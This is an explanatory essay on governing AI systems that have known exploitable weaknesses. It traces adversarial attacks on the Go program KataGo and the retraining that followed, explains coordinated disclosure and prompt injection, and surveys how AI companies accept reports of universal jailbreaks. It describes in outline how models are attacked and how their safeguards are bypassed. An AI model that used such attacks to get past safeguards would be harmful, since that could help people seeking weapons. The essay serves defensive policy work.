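# Governing superhuman AI systems with known exploitable weaknesses

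## What an exploitable superhuman system is, and who could act

A superhuman AI system beats the best humans at a task in ordinary play or use, but the term doesn't describe its worst-case performance. Some superhuman programs lose reliably, and even absurdly, to an opponent who knows a particular trick. Similarly, a chat model that refuses dangerous requests from almost everybody may grant them to a user who finds the right wording. Governing such systems involves deciding who looks for these weaknesses, who is told about them, and what to do about the ones nobody manages to remove.

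### Average case and worst case

A system's average-case performance is how well it does against the opponents or inputs it ordinarily meets, and its worst-case performance is how well it does against someone looking for its failures. These can differ greatly. Suppose a game-playing program beats all but one of a million possible strategies, and always loses to that one. Its average win rate over all strategies is 99.9999 per cent, and its worst-case win rate is zero. A tester who plays a few thousand ordinary games will almost certainly record a perfect score for the program, but anyone who learns the winning strategy can beat it every time.

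In many contests, players cannot be ranked so that each one beats everyone ranked lower. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Mathematicians call this kind of relation non-transitive. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports such a cycle at the top level of Go, although some researchers have argued that these cycles disappear from deep games as players improve. The Go program KataGo beats professionals, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that beats KataGo and loses to most amateurs.

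The usual measure of the gap is exploitability, which Wang and colleagues define as how much more than the game's minimax value an opponent can expect to win by playing the best possible counter to a particular system. The minimax value is what that opponent would get against flawless play. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> positions, but researchers can train an attacker and count its wins to get a lower bound. A failed search for attackers gives no upper bound, so testing can prove that a weakness exists but not that none is left.

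Any system that plays a complex game imperfectly must have some weaknesses, so it is unrealistic to demand none. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) proposes three more modest standards. A system is human-robust if nobody can lure it into game-losing blunders that a human would not make. It is training-compute robust if training a successful attacker takes a great deal of computing power, and inference-compute robust if it can overcome its weaknesses by spending more computation on each move. The definitions were chosen to suit AI agents outside Go as well, because image classifiers and large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them.

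A weakness is a repeatable condition under which a system fails or breaks its intended limits, whether or not anyone has used it. An exploit is a method that reliably triggers the weakness. The best-known exploit for language models is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

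An ordinary software bug is in a specific part of the code. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program accepts more data than it has set aside memory for, and an attacker uses the excess to take control. The programmer fixes this by adding a check on the length of the input, then confirms that the attack now fails and can explain why every other overlong input will fail too.

A learned model's behaviour comes from its weights, numerical parameters that training adjusts over an enormous number of examples. An engineer cannot simply find and correct the few that make it vulnerable to a trick, as they could a faulty line of code. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists the remaining options as retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose. It adds that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. An intruder is either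 inside a server or not, but a spam filter lets some spam through even when it works as intended, so one missed advertisement is not evidence of a defect. On the paper's account, a report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get round the filter.

Security engineers distinguish a fix from a mitigation. According to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), a fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation, such as a filter on incoming traffic, reduces the impact but leaves the code in place. A filter that screens a language model's prompts or answers is therefore a mitigation. Retraining is harder to classify. It changes the part at fault, but there is no faulty code to remove, so engineers can only infer from further tests whether the weakness is gone. People also use "patch" loosely to mean new code, retraining, or a filter around the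 model.

Retraining may also be expensive or infeasible, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out, and it may make the model worse for people who mean no harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a study of industry practice, notes that it is unclear how anyone would validate that a patched model performs as well as the original and no longer has the original's weaknesses. This doubt proved justified for KataGo, since Tseng and colleagues beat the retrained program with a slight variant of the attack it had learned to resist.

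Some weaknesses may be impossible to patch fully. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that it is misleading to compare this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no inherent distinction between data and instruction. The NCSC therefore judges it very possible that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection. It also describes active research on detecting such attacks and on training models to prioritise instructions over anything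 in the data that resembles one.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Many problems with a model involve no attacker, and people who collect reports of problems use several terms for them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting system, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Hazards and vulnerabilities are both conditions that may lead to an incident. The choice between these two terms depends largely on profession, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security specialists using "vulnerability", usually with threats to software in mind.

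A medical chatbot that doubles the recommended dose whenever a question gives the patient's weight in pounds has a flaw from the day it goes online. A safety engineer would call this a hazard, because it could harm a patient without anybody intending it. If an attacker could trigger the same error by planting text on a website that the chatbot reads, a security team would call it a vulnerability. An incident occurs when somebody takes the doubled dose.

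Whether a weakness is called a "vulnerability" or a "flaw" can decide whether anyone accepts a report of it. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard catalogue of publicly known software vulnerabilities, counts only problems that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A Go program that can be tricked leaks no data and keeps running, so its weakness fits that definition poorly, if at all. Cattell and colleagues prefer to define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This definition covers the Go program's weakness, but it depends heavily on what the developer wrote down as the intent.

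### How coordinated disclosure works

People in software security have had about thirty years to work out what someone who finds a vulnerability should do with it. Publishing it immediately informs attackers as well as users, while telling only the maker leaves users unaware and lets the maker take its time. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells those who can repair the weakness, and the public learns of it after an agreed period called the embargo. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases for years, divides the process into six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

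1. Discovery. A finder, who need not be an academic, comes upon the vulnerability.
2. Reporting. The finder, or someone acting for the finder, reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors have the same problem, the report can go to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes it to everyone affected.
3. Validation and prioritisation. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
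4. Remediation. The vendor prepares and tests a patch or a workaround, the reporter confirms that it works, and the coordinator, if there is one, keeps the various vendors in step.
5. Public awareness. The parties publish an advisory, a notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy.
6. Deployment. Each deployer, meaning each organisation that runs the product, installs the patch.

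Most of the disputes are about the embargo. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal period, which both sides should treat as an opening position in a negotiation. Under its own stricter *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if someone is already exploiting the vulnerability, or later if the repair requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC defends the rule by citing its experience that finders who have no responsible channel often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act.

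CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* concedes that announcing a vulnerability without a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until one is available. But keeping it secret is also risky. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, warns that malicious actors may discover the same vulnerability independently during a long embargo, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. The guide also urges vendors to offer safe harbor, a promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take the researcher to court. It tells them to avoid silent fixes, in which the vendor repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it, because customers are far less likely to install an update if they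 haven't been told what it is for.

All of this assumes that the vendor can produce a patch and that deployers will install it. With an AI model, 45 days may pass without a patch, even if the vendor is diligent, because nobody knows how to make one. Publishing the weakness then alerts users but doesn't protect them, and the exploit may keep working for a long time.

### The parties, and where the model runs

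The roles in software disclosure need some adjustment to fit AI. The "vendor" may be two organisations, a developer that trains the model and a host that distributes its files. Users should also be included, because many jailbreaks require only a chat window.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trains the model) | Training data, internal tests and, if it runs the model itself, users' prompts | The weights of the next version; filters and access on its own service |
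| Host (distributes the files) | Which models people download, and complaints about them | Whether the files stay available, and what warnings stand beside them |
| Deployer (builds the model into a product or service) | How the model behaves in that product | Filters, the model's permissions, the choice of model, whether the product runs at all |
| User | The answers to their own prompts | Their own use; whether to report a failure |
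| Independent tester | The answers to test prompts and, with downloaded weights, the inside of the model | Nothing in the system, only what other people know about it |
| Coordinator | Reports about several companies' products | Who learns of a weakness and when |
| Government | Its own test results, and whatever the law lets it demand | Legal duties, official warnings, in some cases access to the market |

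The independent tester is often the first of the seven to understand a weakness but cannot repair it. The developer's options depend mainly on where the model runs.

A served model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it prompts over the internet. Because the developer is both vendor and deployer, it can repair the model and deploy the repair in one step, by replacing the model or adding a filter. Every user then has the repair at the next prompt. The developer can also search its logs for attacks and close the accounts behind them. As a last resort, it can switch the service off, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay after attackers corrupted it with malicious input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* cites this case and notes that suspension may be impossible for systems already running "on the edge", that is, on devices in other people's hands.

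Such control has both benefits and drawbacks for outsiders. Users of a served model cannot easily see which version they are talking to, and Cattell and colleagues observe that nobody can reproduce a problem after it has been repaired. A silent fix does reach every user here, which weakens the usual complaint against it. But other companies may not learn of the weakness, even though their models may share it. Longpre and colleagues found that the recipients of AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default. A new version also does not always replace the old one. Software built around a model may expect outputs of a particular kind, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes systems that have to keep old versions running beside newer ones, so exploitable vulnerabilities often persist for long periods.

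An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. (It counts as open-source only if the code and training information are also available under an open licence.) The developer can publish a corrected version and the host can delete the old files, but only the holder of a downloaded copy can change that copy. A hospital that runs the model will presumably want the correction, but someone who downloaded it to misuse it will not, and can also remove any filter that came with it. In disclosure terms, this attacker is also the deployer. A company that offers the same model as an online service can filter only its own customers' prompts.

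Downloaded weights also make attacks easier to develop. Wang and colleagues needed to run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and they note that an attacker has this access whenever it can run a copy of the system. The attacker can then practise without the developer seeing. Open weights help honest testers too. They can examine the exact version that others are using, repeat one another's results years later, and try out defences without the developer's permission.

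Who should test AI systems that are already in use, and to whom should the testers report what they find? What can anyone do when a repair fails, or when it works but cannot be applied to copies that other people hold?

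## KataGo: a known weakness that retraining did not remove

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. He still improves it, using computing power donated by volunteers. Amateurs and professionals practise against it and use it to analyse their games. Since 2022 researchers have found several ways to beat it reliably, and Wu has retrained it in response. KataGo's networks and training history are public, and the researchers have published their games, so outsiders can follow each attack and repair in unusual detail.

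### Training an opponent for a single program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Either player may pass, and after two passes in a row the game ends and the player who controls more of the board wins.

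KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network proposes moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and the search explores the continuations, running the network again at each new position. Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any person.

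KataGo learned by self-play, training on the moves of both sides in games against itself. Wang and colleagues adapted this method to train an attacker, which they call an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn during the games. The adversary trained only on its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network to predict the replies. This gave it a fairly good model of its actual opponent, whereas a program trained by self-play searches as if its opponent would play the way it does.

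The adversary's network began with random weights, so it lost nearly all its early games. It could still learn from them because KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, which can be learned from a loss too. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. They could do this because Wu releases the networks from every stage of training.

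The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go, every stone still on the board at the end counts as alive. The adversary took a corner and scattered a few stones in the much larger area that KataGo surrounded. A human opponent would concede that those stones were lost, but KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary scored its corner and KataGo got nothing for the larger area because enemy stones remained there.

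This pass attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100, running for one day), or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. But the attack worked only when KataGo searched very little, up to about eight visits per move. The first published version of the research, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), presented only this attack.

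The researchers could stop the pass attack with ordinary code because the faulty behaviour was easy to describe exactly. They added a rule that KataGo may pass only when every remaining move lies in territory that the opponent cannot take away. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. The repaired program played about as well as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unrepaired one when both used 2,048 visits.

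Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired program that discovered the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that link into a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills in its liberties until it can capture the whole ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones, and a novice who had heard of the attack would take one. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

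The cyclic adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, without the passing rule. At ten million visits, where KataGo takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. More search therefore helps KataGo but is not a reliable defence. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about three weeks on a hundred V100s, which is just under 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

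Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers wrote that someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-rated player would rank in the top 250, whereas this adversary loses to weak amateurs. The researcher was replying to a commenter who had taken the low win rates as a sign that the problem was peculiar to KataGo, and who then withdrew the objection.

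The attack took thousands of GPU-days to find, but a strong human player can now carry it out without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's game records. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

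### Why rings of stones cause trouble

Wu offered an explanation in the comments under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo had a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board, so it had to count a large group's liberties by relaying partial counts from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to the west. This works when the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the counts can go round more than once, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as safe when it is about to be captured.

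A network could learn to avoid double counting, but only with a more complicated method that it would rarely need. Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right. His best evidence was that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the other relevant features. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The clearest differences appeared in a few channels of one layer.

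Wu knew about the misjudgement at least a year before there was an exploit. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled testing the Go programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo when players first noticed the problem, in about 2020 or 2021. All of them misjudged the same kind of position. The official training run did not include special positions to correct the weakness until the exploit existed.

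### Retraining, and the attacks that followed

Wu tried to fix the weakness with adversarial training, in which the program practises on the positions it gets wrong. From mid-December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. Wu kept it small so that KataGo would not lose strength in normal games.

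Retraining worked well against the original adversary. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the May 2023 network beat it in 94 per cent of games without any search. The network won all 50 test games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for a further 1,155 GPU-days against retrained networks, and it began to win again. The attack was still cyclic, but the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

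The table shows how the undefended network and the later defences fared against attackers trained to beat them.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by the defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic attack | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| Cyclic positions in training (May 2023 network) | Cyclic, with the ring in a new place | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
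| More of the same training (December 2023 network) | Cyclic, with a new shape inside the ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| The same December 2023 network | Gift attack | 91% at 512 |
| Positions from both those attacks added (May 2024 network) | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Cyclic, from the final round's attacker | 42% at 65,536 |
| The same nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
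| Vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | Cyclic, adapted to the new program | 78% at 65,536 |

The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much adversarial training as its May predecessor. Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the original adversary against a network defended this way raised the adversary's win rate from zero to up to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence.

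The gift attack, which was new, relies on superko, a Go rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back. Superko makes the recapture illegal, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under superko rules and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. The attack took 6 per cent of the computing used to train the victim. It becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more deeply.

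In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training data. The researchers responded with an adversary that made larger rings. It beat the May 2024 network in more than half their games, even when the network used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search needed for superhuman play. That network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo's developers had just begun to release a larger and stronger series, which the published attacks did not target.

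To test whether Wu's training had covered too few attacks, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. In each round KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary, far more than Wu had used, because the researchers were willing to accept some loss of ordinary playing strength. At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it had trained on, and it also remained strong against the earlier ones.

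The defence still failed against new attackers. The last adversary in the series was trained with 26 per cent as much compute as the defender. Another, which had never played the networks from the intermediate rounds, succeeded at moderate search levels with less than 5 per cent as much. Both exploited rings, which varied in ways a human player would find subtle and no harder to deal with, but what the defender learned about one kind did not carry over reliably to the next.

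The researchers also tried replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between distant parts of the board. If Wu was right about the relayed counts, this might have removed the problem. They trained the new program from scratch, and at high search settings it played at about the level of the best professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, it won two of three games against professional players. At 512 visits, it still lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it. It lost far more to a fine-tuned version of that adversary, and Pelrine also beat it by hand.

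That result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolution, but not against the part that blames the rarity of large rings in training, since the transformer also learned from its own games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and blind spots has little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. Wu had said before the experiment that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

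Retraining has worked for at least one other weakness. Go programs used to misplay a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, so KataGo's developers added hand-made positions to its training. One of the researchers wrote on LessWrong that players can no longer use the opening to beat top programs consistently. The experimental transformer, which was trained without such positions, lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying this opening. The flying dagger is probably easier to correct because it is a particular pattern in a corner, whereas a ring can have many shapes and sizes and appear almost anywhere.

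The defences against rings did help. Each form of adversarial training stopped the attacks it had covered, and took little computing to do so. New attackers usually needed more computing for each win, and deep search protected the network better than before. At 4,096 visits, for example, the original adversary had beaten the undefended network almost every time, but after the nine rounds the separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of its games.

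People had mixed success against the retrained networks. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on the later official networks, reports that Pelrine could make the gift attack work only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. He needed more than twenty attempts to reproduce the new cyclic attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but the bigger ring worked on his third attempt against the same network at 4,096 visits.

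Training a Go program on enough different attacks might defend it completely, but those attacks are hard to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate attacks that use less computing, and for training methods that generalise better from the attacks already found.

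### Disclosure to Wu and to everyone else

FAR.AI, the non-profit institute where several of the researchers worked, says in *Beyond the Board* that it disclosed the cyclic exploit in December 2022, but does not detail how it contacted Wu. He had changed the official training run by mid-December. Wang and colleagues gave him game records to use in training, and he independently confirmed both the pass attack and the cyclic attack.

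The researchers kept little about the attack secret. They had already published an earlier version of their work when Wu made the change. They also released the attack code with instructions for running it, and put many of the games on their website. For a month they ran the cyclic adversary on KGS as a public bot named Adversary0. Novices were able to beat it, although it could beat other bots.

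In the RobertJasiek thread, Wu wrote that the latest network had improved a lot, mostly in positions close to the final capture, but was probably "still quite exploitable". He expected later networks to learn to recognise the danger earlier in the game. On LessWrong, about two months after the change, he reported that the network's predictions were still improving and that some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others. Publicity helped, because Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and these went into the training data too.

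The later attacks were handled more like coordinated disclosure. The researchers told Wu about the gift attack and the new cyclic attack, and he added positions from both to KataGo's training data in February 2024, about four months before Tseng and colleagues first released their paper. Wu also discussed the training with them and helped them describe the two attacks. The extra time did not produce a complete repair, since the attack with the bigger ring succeeded.

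A better network protects only the people who install it. Neither Wu nor the researchers operated the KataGo bots on public servers, except for the researchers' own. In the thread about Pelrine's victories, one user supposed that the bots on KGS had not yet received the retrained network, and mentioned a middling amateur on another server, OGS, who had reported beating a bot with the trick two months before. Nobody seems to have recorded how many bots ran old networks or for how long.

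### The networks of 2026

KataGo's current networks differ from all the official ones that the researchers attacked. KataGo's release notes from May 2026 describe experimental support for training transformers, though the playing program could not yet run them. Version 1.17.0 added support for running them on 29 July. According to KataGo's training site, the first transformers joined the official run on 25 August, and the run soon switched its self-play to them. By mid-September, the site's strongest confidently rated network was a transformer. The developers think even these networks are weaker than they should be because of training problems, which the developers are trying to solve.

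As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on these transformers, so it is unknown whether they still have the cyclic weakness. The experimental transformer's defeat is a reason to test them, but it doesn't show that they share the weakness. That program had a much smaller training budget and learned only from its own ordinary games, while the new networks come from a run that began to include cyclic positions in 2022. Tseng and colleagues also mention a separate study in which a network combining convolution with transformer layers handled a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network did, but still got some of them wrong.

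KataGo's own ratings cannot show whether a network is still exploitable. They come from more than two million games between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the training site. The site includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none was trained specifically to exploit the others. A network could therefore have the highest rating on the site and still lose nearly every game to an adversary like the one that beat its predecessors.

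AI Sensei, a company that analyses Go games online, announced in *Transformers are here* that it had moved its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer about a week after the release, so its users received the transformer without installing anything. KataGo's developers can stop old downloaded versions from contributing games to the training run, as they did in September 2026, but people can still use those versions to play.

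### If more than a game were at stake

No law required Wu to answer the researchers or retrain his program, which he was giving away, but he did both quickly. The harm was mostly limited to lost games of Go, so there was a good case for full publication. Publishing let others check the results and helped players find more positions for the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. For such systems, published examples of successful attacks would also show people how to cause harm, so the decision to publish before a fix existed would be much harder.

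A high-stakes repair would also need a stricter test than replaying the old attack. The May 2023 network beat the original adversary in all 50 games at 32 visits, and the remaining weakness showed up only in games against an attacker trained against the new networks. For a trading system or a car, someone with enough access to the system would have to train new attackers after every important repair. Volunteers can't reasonably be expected to pay for thousands of GPU-days each time, so the company that sells the system or a public body would have to pay.

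Developers also have to decide how much ordinary performance to give up for safety. Wu put cyclic positions into fewer than one in a hundred training games to preserve KataGo's normal strength, a reasonable choice for a program that people use to study Go. Tseng and colleagues had different priorities and used a much larger share. If a system's failure could injure people who never chose to use it, its developer should not make that decision alone.

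The system's operators would need to know about the weakness and be able to act on it before a repair was ready. They might restrict where the system operates, switch it off, or have a person watch for the known pattern. Human monitoring would be feasible in Go because players can easily learn to recognise a ring in danger. The operators could not rely on the program's own evaluation for warning, because KataGo's estimate of its chances often collapsed only one move before the capture, when the ring was already lost.

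## Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models: where a finder can report them

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may need to report it to several competing companies, unlike the researchers who beat KataGo, who had only one developer to contact and got a reply from him. Not all of these companies accept such reports. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, tried to report a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok models.

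### An unanswered email

The company's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, does not cover problems with its models. Under its rules, those go to a safety email address, so Barton-Cooper wrote there. He attached screenshots of several dangerous answers, including partly redacted instructions for building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that he received only an automated reply.

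This is only Barton-Cooper's account, and xAI may have acted on the email without telling him. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company ignored a report or quietly fixed the problem. Either way, xAI did not tell him whether the weakness remained, when he could safely publish, or whether anyone had warned its competitors.

His co-author, Adam Gleave, worked on the KataGo attacks and runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. Even with those contacts, Gleave finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and do not guarantee that they will act.

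### One jailbreak, many products

A weakness in one model can affect other companies in two ways. Many products may run on the same model, as when other companies build Claude into their software. The same attack may also work on separately trained models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that an attack on one system will likely work on another, and that a finder might ideally report it to a dozen or more organisations. Filling in all their forms could take a day or longer.

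Not every jailbreak transfers, because some companies defend their models much better than others. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. A model that withstands one test may still be vulnerable, however. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has also gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

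A finder therefore can't assume that every company's model has the weakness, or that only one does. They could check by trying the jailbreak on each model, but this would usually break each company's usage policy.

### What five companies accept

OpenAI has a public programme for safety problems and a private one for jailbreaks. When OpenAI (2026) launched the public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it invited reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, but excluded jailbreaks. It said it might consider other flaws case by case if they led directly to user harm and had a discrete fix. OpenAI also has a public form designed for ordinary users to report harmful content.

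The private programme is for universal jailbreaks that defeat OpenAI's biological safeguards. In the version for GPT-5.5, participants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted. The NDA in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

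OpenAI pays more for the most serious conventional bugs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes base rewards of up to $100,000 for exceptional security findings, plus bonuses. Reports that include a reliable demonstration of the bug earn more because they help engineers isolate and fix it.

Anthropic runs a similar private bounty. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the current filters. Anthropic scores the model's answers for detail and accuracy on an internal rubric and decides at its own discretion which jailbreaks to pay for. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it,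 but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that it has already fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own pages mention only biology. Someone with a jailbreak like the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI would have to show that it also produced detailed biological answers. The essay also criticises bounties that open for only a month or two, but both of these programmes now run continuously. The criticism still applies to other kinds of harm, except that Anthropic also accepts cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 from anyone, though it neither requires an NDA nor pays for these reports.

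Google excluded jailbreaks from the AI bounty it introduced in October 2025, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. Google asked people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products instead, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a programme that rewards individual bugs is unsuited to them. Earlier rules, in Google (2023), also excluded harmful answers that anyone could already find online.

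Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right, because a company can often filter out a particular method quickly, but as the KataGo repairs showed, stopping one attack does not remove the weakness behind it. Even if a lasting repair takes years, the people working on it need to know how the jailbreak works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found that they could flag an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to describe the method. They received no acknowledgement. Google has a separate form for unlawful content, but it warns that the company may take no action. Google could open a confidential channel for reporting jailbreaks without paying for the reports.

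The essay says that Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes too.

| Company | Where a finder can send a jailbreak | Confidentiality | Who grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biological bounty, by application | NDA | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Private biological bounty, by application; open cyber programme for Claude Fable 5 | NDA for the biological bounty, even after a repair; none for the cyber programme | Anthropic |
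| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | No agreement to sign | Google, without reporting back |
| Meta | Nowhere in its disclosure programme | Not applicable | Nobody |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | No agreement to sign | No known process |

OpenAI and Anthropic grade the reports themselves, so they may rate the same finding differently. Each also has a reason to rate it low, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Companies have begun to develop a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, but someone who finds a biological jailbreak cannot see the grading rubric before submitting it.

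### The case for confidentiality

The companies have good reason to keep jailbreaks secret. Many software exploits take skill to use, but a jailbreak may be text that anyone can paste into a chat window, and people who want to do harm are looking for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks.

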